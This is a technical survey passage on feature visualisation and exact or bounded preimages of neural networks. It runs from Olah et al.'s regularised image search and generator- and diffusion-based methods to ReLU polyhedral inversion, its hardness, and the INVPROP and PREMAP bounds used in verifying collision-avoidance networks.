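In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined several simple techniques to visualise every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They first chose an objective, which could be one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer (as in DeepDream) or a class. They mostly used channels. For classes, they preferred raw scores to probabilities, as Simonyan and colleagues had, but noted that probabilities also work with a strong generator prior.

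Without further restrictions, the search fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter covers three pixels and moves two at a time, so it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two outputs each, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 to only one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5 as at pixels 2, 4 and 6, even on a blank image, and every step of the search adds this alternating pattern to the picture.

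To suppress such patterns, they randomly transform the image before each step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, resizing it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. The search then favours images that score well on average over these changes. A pattern of alternating light and dark pixels turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so its effects largely cancel out, while a curve 20 pixels wide hardly changes. The technique assumes that whatever the unit detects survives small shifts and rotations, so it would hide a unit's preference for an exact position.

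They also change the coordinates in which the search moves. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, ranging from broad changes of brightness to pixel-by-pixel detail. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues therefore search over numbers u, and multiply each by a scale s that reflects its wave's usual strength before converting the result to pixels. If g is the derivative of the unit's value with respect to a wave's strength, the chain rule gives s·g as the derivative with respect to u. One gradient step then changes the wave by

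η · s² · g

For the same g, a broad wave with s = 1 grows 100 times as fast as a fine wave with s = 0.1. Their optimiser, Adam, evens out the step sizes, which brings the ratio closer to 10. Colours need a similar correction because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The researchers measured these correlations in the training set and removed them from the coordinates.

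The new coordinates don't change any image's score, so the maxima stay the same, but they do affect which maximum the search reaches and how quickly. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a prior. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was just slow. But the new coordinates also reduced fine patterns when all other restrictions were off.

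### Several images for one unit

A single image may show only one of the things that excite a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix,

G_ij = Σ_xy a_i(x,y) · a_j(x,y)

where a_i(x,y) is the value of channel i at position (x,y). The matrix records which channels are active together, but not where, so moving the same pattern elsewhere hardly counts as a difference. The diversity term is minus the cosine similarity between the matrices, summed over all pairs of images.

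One unit's ordinary visualisation had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that strongly activated the unit supported this description, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right things to visualise. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ.

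Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from unrestricted search to choosing from real photographs. Unrestricted search finds adversarial patterns. With real photographs, it is hard to separate what makes a unit respond from the things that usually accompany it. Learned priors lie close to the photograph end.

### Searching a generator's codes for a unit

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, moved the search from pixels to the code h of an image generator G. They solve

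maximise over h: a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

with λ = 0.005. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations of fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. The researchers also clip each entry of the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improves the images substantially.

Generators that invert convolutional layers produce repeated fragments, while those that invert fully connected layers produce coherent objects. The researchers suggest this is because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small part of the picture, whereas a number in fc6, a fully connected layer, can affect all of it.

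The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, and a search for the nearest training photographs found no sign of copying. The generator also worked well for a similarly designed network trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and the deeper ResNet-50, although both networks classify photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. A poor image is therefore weak evidence about how well a network has learned the class, because it may reflect a mismatch between generator and network, or a harder search through more layers.

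Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. Choosing settings this way makes sense if the aim is to produce legible images, but the images' realism then cannot count as evidence about the unit.

### Sampling instead of maximising

The generator gave nearly the same picture from different starting points. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of one plant on a green background. This matched the photographs that excite the unit most, but not the variety of cardoon photographs in general. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a method unrelated to the Plug and Play attack, therefore tried to sample images from

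p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is the probability of an image and p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class y. For a hidden unit, p(y | x) becomes the probability that the unit is active. The update rule is

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a more typical photograph of any subject. The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen class. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which keeps the search from settling on one picture. Earlier methods are special cases. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) gives the search that finds fooling images, and (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian p(x) gives the L2 penalty.

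Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the rule needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder R, trained to remove noise of variance σ², supplies an approximation:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

If the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, the true gradient is −x. The best possible denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²). For x = 2 and σ² = 0.01, it returns 1.980, and the formula gives −1.98, close to the true value of −2.

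When applied to pixels, the method modelled photographs poorly and moved slowly from one kind of image to another. The researchers therefore applied the same rule to the generator's code. Adding a separate autoencoder for the codes helped little. The best version used the generator and the fc6 encoder together as the autoencoder and produced varied, often nearly photographic images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

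An exact sampler would need very small steps with ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate values worked better, and in one version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻⁵. With so little noise, the procedure is closer to a search for a maximum than the probability formula implies, and the share of generated images that show a feature is not a reliable estimate of that feature's probability.

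### What came from the unit?

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that grass in a synthetic image made for a "lawn mower" unit is stronger evidence that the unit responds to grass than grass in a photograph would be. This is sound if the search adds grass only when grass raises the activation. But a generator trained on photographs, where mowers are mostly on grass, may draw grass because it usually appears with mowers. To check whether the unit responds to the grass, one would have to replace the grass in the image and measure the activation again.

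The difficulty is easy to reproduce with two pixels. Suppose a generator can draw only images of the form (h, h), with h between 0 and 1, and we visualise two units:

a = x1 + x2
b = 3·x1 − x2

On the generator's images both units equal 2h, so the search returns (1, 1) for both. Someone who sees the picture will conclude that both units detect two bright pixels. But b is 2 at (1, 1) and 3 at (1, 0), because brightening the second pixel lowers it. The picture misleads when real inputs vary in ways the generator cannot produce. If real images always had equal pixels, the units would never differ in use and the mistake would do no harm.

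In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a strong prior makes it unclear where a feature comes from, but they found their generator less restrictive than expected. It could produce blurry and cut-up images. When they trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, its visualisations also had the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. This test shows that the network influences the colours, but it does not settle where a particular object, such as the grass, comes from.

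A visualisation can still suggest something to test. When the researchers searched for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds, which suggested that the network could report a bird when it saw only a branch. They confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph, after which the network still reported one.

### Many images within a chosen range

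Real photographs rarely drive a unit anywhere near its maximum. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, ask instead which natural-looking images give a value within a chosen range,

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂

This inverse set is the part of the range's preimage that consists of plausible images. For one logistic neuron with z₂ = 1, and leaving aside whether the images look natural, it is simply the part of the pixel cube on one side of a flat boundary. For deep networks they draw a sample of it:

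1. Start with 10 random codes for an image generator.
2. Change the codes to push the images apart, as measured by their fc6 activations, while driving the unit's value into the range. Stop as soon as all 10 images are inside.
3. Take one more gradient step, which moves the images away from one another and from earlier ones, and keep those still in the range.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 500 images.

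For a CaffeNet unit known to detect faces, images with activations between 170 and 200 showed mostly human faces, while those with activations between 260 and 300 showed furry dog faces. Someone who saw only a maximised image could conclude that the unit detects dogs and miss its response to human faces. For the "volcano" unit, images with lower activations had less lava and smoke, and some images with high activations showed lava flowing through water without any volcano.

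Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán report that their method produces more diverse images than Plug and Play Generative Networks. The average distance between two images was 5.58 with their method and 4.82 with Plug and Play for "volcano", and 6.00 and 4.99 for "cardoon". The comparison favours their method because it directly increases this distance, measured with the same encoder.

Anyone can check any image in the sample by running the network forwards on it. But the 500 images may not cover the whole set, and their proportions don't reflect how common each kind is, because the method pushes images apart. The sample also leaves out images the generator can't produce.

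### Fixing frequencies and matching features

By the 2020s, these methods had trouble with larger networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which works without a generator. In the Fourier transform, each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed at values typical of photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

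x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the whole image, treated as a vector. MACO in effect fixes the length separately for each frequency, so fine noise cannot grow at the expense of broad shapes. The coordinates used by Olah and colleagues only slow the growth of this noise.

An image with typical Fourier magnitudes may still not look natural, because the magnitudes alone do not determine the picture. For example, the four-pixel images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) have exactly the same magnitudes, but the first is a bright spot on a darker background and the second is a dark spot on a brighter one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that MACO produces clearly better images than the earlier Fourier method, both by eye and by quantitative measures, and presents it as the first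 method to work on large modern networks without a learned image model. In the original MACO paper's human study, a vision transformer was still harder to interpret than two convolutional networks.

*VITAL* (2025) compares synthetic and real images by their activations inside the network. Its method, sort matching, sorts a feature's values for each and penalises the differences between values of the same rank. This captures more than the mean and variance. For example, the values (0, 0, 3, 3) and (0.63, 0.63, 0.63, 4.10) have the same mean and variance, to rounding, but the first set describes a feature that fills half the image and the second describes a feature that is strong in a single place. Sort matching distinguishes them, though it ignores where in the image the values occur.

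The network under study assigned VITAL's images to the intended class more often than MACO's. When CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified the images, VITAL beat all the compared methods by a wide margin. Two user studies also favoured it. Some of the images look like paintings. Recognition by CLIP is good evidence that an image is legible, but part of what CLIP recognises may come from the real images used for matching, so the score does not show how much the unit itself contributed.

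### Diffusion guided by words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for a text prompt instead of an image:

1. A short list of trainable vectors steers BERT, a language model, as it fills the blanks in a sentence with words.
2. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws a picture from the sentence.
3. The classifier under study scores the picture, and its gradient flows back through both models to the trainable vectors, which are the only numbers that change.

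Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. The gradient also becomes very weak as it passes back through the two models, so an additional loss encourages BERT to repeat the words that have done best so far. Finally, another model captions the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

The researchers generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the class. People had judged the classifier's relevant features to be part of the object ("core") for half of the classes and incidental, such as the background ("spurious"), for the other half.

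| Source of the prompt | Spurious | Core | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

The class name is a useful control because it contains nothing learned from the classifier. It activates the class in almost two thirds of the images, and for core features it does nearly as well as DEXTER. High activation is therefore weak evidence that a realistic image reveals anything specific to the network. DEXTER's 20-point advantage on spurious features is better evidence, since the search found cues that the class name doesn't supply. For "dog sled", none of the five most active features was a sled.

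Carnemolla and colleagues also tested for bias from the language and image models by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". It still recovered features of the right class. But this tests only the choice of words, and Stable Diffusion still fills in whatever the words leave open. A prompt is also a poor way to describe a texture or shape that has no name.

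### Diffusion guided by feature maps

*FeatInv* (2025) gives a diffusion model much more detail by using a photograph's last feature map, the grid of activations just before the network averages over positions. A trainable attachment, the ControlNet, feeds this grid into a frozen diffusion model. The diffusion model also receives the same generic text prompt for every image. Training takes about two days on two graphics processors for each network. Different random seeds give different pictures for the same feature map.

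The test used 10,000 photographs. Cosine similarity measures how well the reconstruction's features match the original's, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The table also gives the share of reconstructions with the same top label as the original photograph. For comparison, the last column shows how often the network correctly labelled images that the diffusion model generated from a prompt naming the class and its broader category.

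| Network | Cosine similarity | Same label as original | Right label, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

A matching label is therefore easy to obtain without any feature map. But the reconstructions preserve much more than the label, and those for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely follow the original's layout, colours and fine details. When FeatInv received only the feature map's average over positions, similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 and the layout was lost, so much of this information is in the positions.

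A cosine similarity of 0.61 still means an angle of about 52 degrees between the two sets of features. These images look natural and resemble the original, but their features differ too much for them to be in the feature map's preimage. Mahendran and Vedaldi had the opposite problem in 2014, when weak penalties produced images that matched the target features accurately but looked nothing like photographs.

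FeatInv can also reduce the prior's influence by comparing two images. It weakens one direction or group of directions in the feature map to a quarter of its strength, then generates images from the original and altered maps with the same random seed. For photographs of a small blue bird, the comparison highlighted the background, the bird's head and breast, or the branches, depending on which directions were weakened. Details that the diffusion model adds to both images cancel out. However, the model still determines how the change looks, and an altered feature map may be unlike any in its training data.

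### The smallest change to natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in May 2026, describe a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's value. They look for the distribution q that is closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those whose average activation is at least m. The solution is

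q(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β grows with the required activation m. If s(x) is log p(y | x) and β = 1, this is the distribution that Plug and Play Generative Networks aimed to sample.

Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit a value of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. Keeping only images with a value of at least 1 leaves 90% ones and 10% twos, with an average of 1.1 and a divergence from p of 2.30. The formula reaches the same average with exp(β) = 11, which gives 29% zeros, 32% ones and 39% twos, and a divergence of only 1.51. It also avoids a sharp cut-off, where a small change in the threshold can replace many of the selected images. However, 29% of the images in this example do not activate the unit, because the constraint applies only to the average.

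Zhou and colleagues object to ordinary regularised searches because the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution over 3,072 numbers, the most probable point is all zeros, but nearly every sample has a length close to 55. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) may similarly return an image very unlike typical samples from the prior.

Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses a ready-made diffusion model for p. At each step from noise to picture, the diffusion model predicts the finished image, and EnergyDPS adds the gradient of the unit's value on that prediction, scaled in proportion to β. The units come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhou and colleagues trained this relative on DINOv3, a large vision model, and compared methods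 on 100 random features at similar activations.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM rate image quality without reference to the unit, so any good photograph would score well on them. The human rating is more relevant. Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set of four shared a theme. However, they compared only generated images and did not see the photographs that activate each feature most. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than a direct search.

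One of the paper's experiments shows that very different images can produce nearly the same activation. Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's value between about 16 and 18 while guiding the sampler more and more strongly towards a fixed text description. The image's agreement with the text rose from 4 to 41 on CLIP's scale, and the content changed completely. They use this result to argue against guiding a visualisation with text. It also means that a diffusion model's biases could change the picture without noticeably changing the activation.

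They acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. By the formula, a noise pattern that is e^1000 times less probable than a typical photograph becomes equally probable under q only when its β·s is 1,000 higher than the photograph's. With β = 10, the unit's value s would have to be 100 higher. A unit could respond several times more strongly to such noise than to any photograph, and none of the sampled images would show it.

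## Exact preimages of ReLU networks (1999–2026)

A ReLU network is affine within each linear region, so one can compute its preimage region by region using only linear equations and inequalities. Maire (1999) developed this kind of calculation in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, before ReLU came into common use, because he wanted to rewrite networks as if-then rules. A rule such as "if the inputs satisfy these inequalities, the answer is class A" describes a polyhedron, and the polyhedra described by all the rules for class A make up its preimage.

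Networks of the time used sigmoids, so the calculation required replacing each sigmoid with straight segments. The rules could match the network's behaviour as closely as desired, but they remained approximate. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, extended the method to ReLU, which the earlier work's assumptions had excluded. They point out that ReLU already consists of straight segments, so the result is exact. They suggest that few researchers knew of the method because it predated ReLU networks.

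### Carrying polyhedra back through a network

The calculation starts from a flat-sided set of outputs, {y : C·y ≤ d}, where each row of C and the matching entry of d give one inequality. For example, the set where class 1 scores highest of three is given by y2 − y1 ≤ 0 and y3 − y1 ≤ 0.

To go back through an affine layer, y = W·x + b, one substitutes the layer's formula into the inequalities:

C·W·x ≤ d − C·b

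This is again a polyhedron. The step does not invert W, so it works for any weight matrix, including those that make a pseudoinverse unstable. If the new inequalities contradict one another, the preimage is empty.

To go back through a ReLU, one first chooses which neurons are active. Let D be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. For every z with this pattern, ReLU(z) = D·z, so the part of the preimage that belongs to the pattern is

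C·D·z ≤ d
z_i ≥ 0 for each active neuron
z_i ≤ 0 for each inactive neuron

A layer with n neurons has 2^n activation patterns. Each pattern gives one polyhedron, possibly empty, and the whole preimage is the union of these polyhedra. The method then takes each non-empty polyhedron back through the preceding affine layer, splits it again at the ReLU before that, and continues to the input.

In an example from Forets and Schilling, the last layer computes −0.46·z1 + 0.32·z2 + 2 and the output must lie between 2 and 3. The layer's inputs must therefore lie in the band 0 ≤ −0.46·z1 + 0.32·z2 ≤ 1. If z1 and z2 are outputs of a ReLU, the band has the following preimage, where z1 and z2 now stand for the values before the ReLU.

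| Active neurons | What the band requires | Piece of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0 ≤ −0.46·z1 + 0.32·z2 ≤ 1 | the part of the band where both values are positive |
| z2 only | 0 ≤ 0.32·z2 ≤ 1 | z1 ≤ 0, with z2 between 0 and 3.125 |
| z1 only | 0 ≤ −0.46·z1 ≤ 1 | empty, because z1 is positive |
| none | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1 | the whole quadrant where z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 |

The inequalities describe the infinite quadrant in the last row as easily as the other pieces, whereas the pseudoinverse methods of the 1990s could not handle an inactive ReLU.

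With k layers of n neurons, the number of pieces can reach 2^(kn). Two layers of ten neurons have 1,048,576 combined patterns, but most patterns cannot occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, the ten neurons of the first layer correspond to ten lines, which cut the plane into at most 56 parts. Within each part, the ten neurons of the second layer again correspond to ten lines, so the network has at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 linear regions. An algorithm that tests every pattern still has to work out which of the 1,048,576 no input can produce.

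Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, write the solutions as a formula instead. Suppose a linear layer has N inputs and a smaller number M of outputs. They divide the inputs into x₁, with M entries, and x₂, with the remaining N − M, and divide the weight matrix to match. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of removing one unknown at a time, then solves

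W₁·x₁ = y − b − W₂·x₂

Each value of x₂ gives one solution, and varying x₂ gives them all. For a neuron that adds two inputs and outputs 2, the formula is x₁ = 2 − x₂. A pseudoinverse and a null space describe the same line, but here the free variable is one of the inputs, which makes limits on the inputs easy to apply. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1.5, x₂ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The general formula keeps the output as a symbol, y, so the same formula works for every output.

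For ReLU and similar activation functions, Nancy and colleagues split the problem into linear cases. They acknowledge that the running time grows exponentially, which rules out large networks unless one looks for only some of the solutions. Their method also assumes that every square matrix involved is invertible, which fails if, for example, two neurons have the same weights. Where a layer has more outputs than inputs, most outputs have no preimage. For these, they suggest inverting the nearest output that has one, which gives a preimage of that output instead of the original.

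### A "3", a "6" and a "4" with the same features

If two images produce the same values in one layer, they also produce the same values in all later layers. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) altered a picture of a "3" until it looked like a "6" and, separately, until it looked like a "4", without changing the output of any of the 100 ReLU neurons in the network's first layer. The network must therefore give all three pictures the same label.

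Much of this follows from the layer's width. With 784 pixels and only 100 neurons, an image could change in at least 684 independent directions without affecting the layer's output, even if the neurons were purely linear. Inactive ReLUs add more such directions.

Behrmann and colleagues also worked out when the preimage of a layer's output is a single point, a bounded region or an unbounded one. It is a single point if the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space. Otherwise, the input can move in some directions without changing any active neuron, and the preimage is bounded if moving in every such direction eventually switches on an inactive neuron. With k independent directions, this takes at least k + 1 inactive neurons, just as it takes at least three straight walls to enclose an area of floor. A linear program can test whether the preimage is bounded.

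They applied the test to a network with 3,500 neurons in its first layer. When a test image activated at least 784 of these neurons, there were enough equations to determine it, which they took to mean that its preimage was a single point. Images that activated fewer than 723 had unbounded preimages, and those in between had either kind, bounded or unbounded. In initial experiments with bounded preimages, the possible changes to an image were too small to see. The result for the "3" therefore does not hold for every layer, and a wide first layer can preserve an image almost completely.

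"Unbounded" here assumes that inputs can be any real numbers. Pixel values have limits, and adding these limits to the inequalities always makes the set of valid images in a preimage bounded. That set can still contain images as different as a "3" and a "6" if enough directions remain free.

### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance network

For a network with few inputs, the preimage of a whole decision can be more useful than that of a single output. Matoba and Fleuret showed this in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), using a system that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can compute good advice by dynamic programming, but evaluating the resulting policy takes too much computing power for certified onboard equipment, so they train small networks to imitate it. Even an accurate network can be badly wrong for some inputs.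 Matoba and Fleuret mention an earlier finding that such a network can fail to advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

The network takes in two distances and the angle between the aircraft, scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and gives the one with the highest score. The set of outputs in which a particular score is highest has flat sides, so its preimage is a union of polyhedra. Together, the five preimages show which advice the network gives for every input.

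Standard verification answers a yes-or-no question about one step, such as whether any input in a given region leads to forbidden advice. A safety engineer also wants to know whether two aircraft could come too close after many steps. Julian and Kochenderfer approached this in 2019 by dividing the possible situations into small cells, finding every piece of advice the network could give in each, and tracing which cells the aircraft could reach next. If a cell lies across the border between "weak left" and "strong left", the method has to treat both as possible everywhere in the cell. It therefore counts some unreachable situations as reachable, and the error grows with each step.

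Matoba and Fleuret found that with 40 divisions per input, at least 5.1% of the cells had corners that received different advice. With 200 divisions the figure fell to 1.0%, but the number of cells rose from 64,000 to 8 million. Doubling the resolution generally halves the share of ambiguous cells and multiplies the number of cells by eight. Exact preimages remove the ambiguity because they group situations by the advice the network actually gives. One computes the five preimages once, then repeatedly intersects them with the set of reachable situations and applies the aircraft's possible movements. Any guarantee still depends on the assumptions about how the other aircraft can move.

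The computing time is less certain. The cell method needs up to five verifications per cell, whereas the exact method needs five preimages in all. Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes about as long as one verification. Both computations can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

In principle the method also applies to image classifiers. Convolution and average pooling are linear, and max pooling can be built from ReLU and linear steps because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A final softmax does not change which class scores highest, so one can leave it out when only the top class matters. It is needed to find all the images with a probability of at least 0.9 for some class, and with three or more classes the corresponding set of scores has a curved boundary, which ReLU and linear steps cannot represent exactly.

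### Why deeper networks are hard to invert

Matoba and Fleuret's network was small. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) studied how the difficulty grows with depth when recovering the code z from which an image generator produced an image x. For a single ReLU layer, a linear program can solve the active neurons' equations together with the inactive neurons' inequalities in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With a second layer, the solution must also be a vector that the layer before can produce. There may be infinitely many solutions, only a few of which qualify. The preimage of a deeper network can also be non-convex, like the bent path in the two-input example at the start, so a single linear program cannot describe it.

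Lei and colleagues proved that merely deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete for a two-layer network whose inputs are all 1 or −1. Their proof shows that such a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, a neuron can compute

ReLU(−A − B + C − 2)

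This is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that violates the condition, and 0 otherwise. If the network has one such neuron per condition and outputs their sum, the output is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. A fast way to decide whether 0 has an empty preimage would therefore also solve 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) extends the result to real-valued inputs, using a network with four layers and two outputs. The network limits each input to the range from −1 to 1, and its second output is the sum of the absolute values of the limited inputs. With n inputs, this sum is n only if every limited value is exactly 1 or −1. Finding an input that gives the output (0, n) therefore means solving the same logic problem. The paper also shows that exact inversion takes exponential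 time in the length of the code if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which is widely used but unproven, is roughly that no general method for such logic problems is much faster than trying every combination.

These results concern the worst case. As with any NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is easy to check. Once we know which neurons are active, we only have to solve a linear system, so the hard part is finding the activation pattern. In a particular trained network, there may be far fewer possible patterns than in the worst case, or the right one may be directly identifiable.

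Random expanding networks are an example of the latter. Lei and colleagues assume that the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and that each layer has at least 2.1 times as many neurons as the one before. About half of the neurons are then active, so a layer with k inputs supplies about 1.05k equations, which is normally enough to determine all k inputs. Solving these equations layer by layer, starting from the output, recovers the network's input. The guarantee becomes strong only when layers are large. With 100 inputs and 210 neurons, the number of active neurons falls below 100 about 22% of the time. With 10,000 inputs and 21,000 neurons, the number of active neurons almost never falls below 10,000.

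Image classifiers do not meet these conditions because they turn many pixels into a few scores. Image generators do expand their inputs, but training makes their weights non-random. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) extends layer-by-layer inversion to these generators by treating each step as sparse coding, which means finding a vector with few nonzero entries that accounts for the observed values. The method has guarantees and did better than gradient descent in the paper's experiments.

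When the observed image contains noise, Lei and colleagues replace each equation with a range of allowed values and solve a linear program per layer. They bound the error in the code by (2/c)^d times the noise, where d is the number of layers and c is a constant that depends on the weights. If c = 1, the noise could grow 16-fold over four layers and about 1,000-fold over ten. The method also needs enough hidden values to stand out clearly from the noise, or it may mistake an inactive neuron for an active one.

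Inverting a leaky ReLU network requires no search for patterns, because each neuron's output has the same sign as its input. If each layer's weight matrix has full rank and at least as many rows as columns, the code is unique and linear algebra finds it. Behrmann and colleagues caution that activation functions of this kind keep the information ReLU loses but make the inverse unstable. With the usual slope of 0.1 for negative numbers, undoing the function multiplies a negative value, and any error in it, by 10. Ignoring the weights, six layers could multiply an error by up to a million.

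### Bounding the preimage from outside and inside

An approximate preimage is enough for many engineering questions. To prove that only situations in a certain region lead to dangerous advice, one needs a set that contains the whole preimage of that advice, though the set may be somewhat too large. To prove that a network gives the right advice in at least 90% of situations, one needs a set that lies entirely inside the preimage of the right advice.

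*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that computes an outer region. It bounds the values that each neuron can take when the output satisfies the chosen constraints, then uses these bounds to tighten one another over several passes. The output constraints thus help to limit the hidden layers, which ordinary verification bounds only from the input side. INVPROP runs on graphics processors and does not need a linear programming solver. The paper reports that, in certain settings, INVPROP's outer regions were over 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and took less than half the time to compute. The algorithm can be used to find out which states of a controlled system are safe and to detect inputs unlike the training data.

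Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, compute both inner and outer regions. Their method replaces each ReLU whose state is uncertain with two straight lines. If the neuron's input h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear function that is never above the network's output and another that is never below it. Where the lower function satisfies the output condition, the network must satisfy it too, so those inputs form an inner region. Where the upper function fails it, the network must fail, so the remaining inputs form an outer region.

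For a single neuron ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0.5 exactly when x is between 0.5 and 3. The upper line, 0.75·(x + 1), reaches 0.5 at x = −1/3, so the outer region runs from −1/3 to 3. With α = 0.5, the lower line, αx, reaches 0.5 at x = 1, so the inner region runs from 1 to 3. The inner region happens to be exact with α = 1 and is empty with α = 0.1. PREMAP therefore uses gradient descent to adjust α and enlarge the inner region, or to adjust the corresponding parameters and shrink the outer one.

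It also helps to treat x below 0 and x above 0 separately. The neuron is then always inactive in one part and always active in the other, so both lines coincide with the ReLU and both regions are exact. PREMAP repeatedly splits the part of the input space where its approximation is worst and computes new bounds for the two halves. It can divide the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs, or split on whether a neuron is active, which is necessary for images. Random samples guide these choices, but the linear bounds alone guarantee that one region contains another.

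Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Matoba and Fleuret's exact one on two small tasks. In one, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons assigns a position to one of four parking lots. The other uses nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The table gives averages, and the last column gives the volume of each result divided by the estimated volume of the true preimage.

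| Task | Method | Pieces | Seconds | Relative volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | exact | 13 | 3,175 | 1 |
| Parking | INVPROP, outer | – | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Parking | INVPROP, inner | – | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| Parking | PREMAP, outer | 4 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Parking | PREMAP, inner | 4 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | exact | 131 | 6,363 | 1 |
| Aircraft | PREMAP, outer | 1 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
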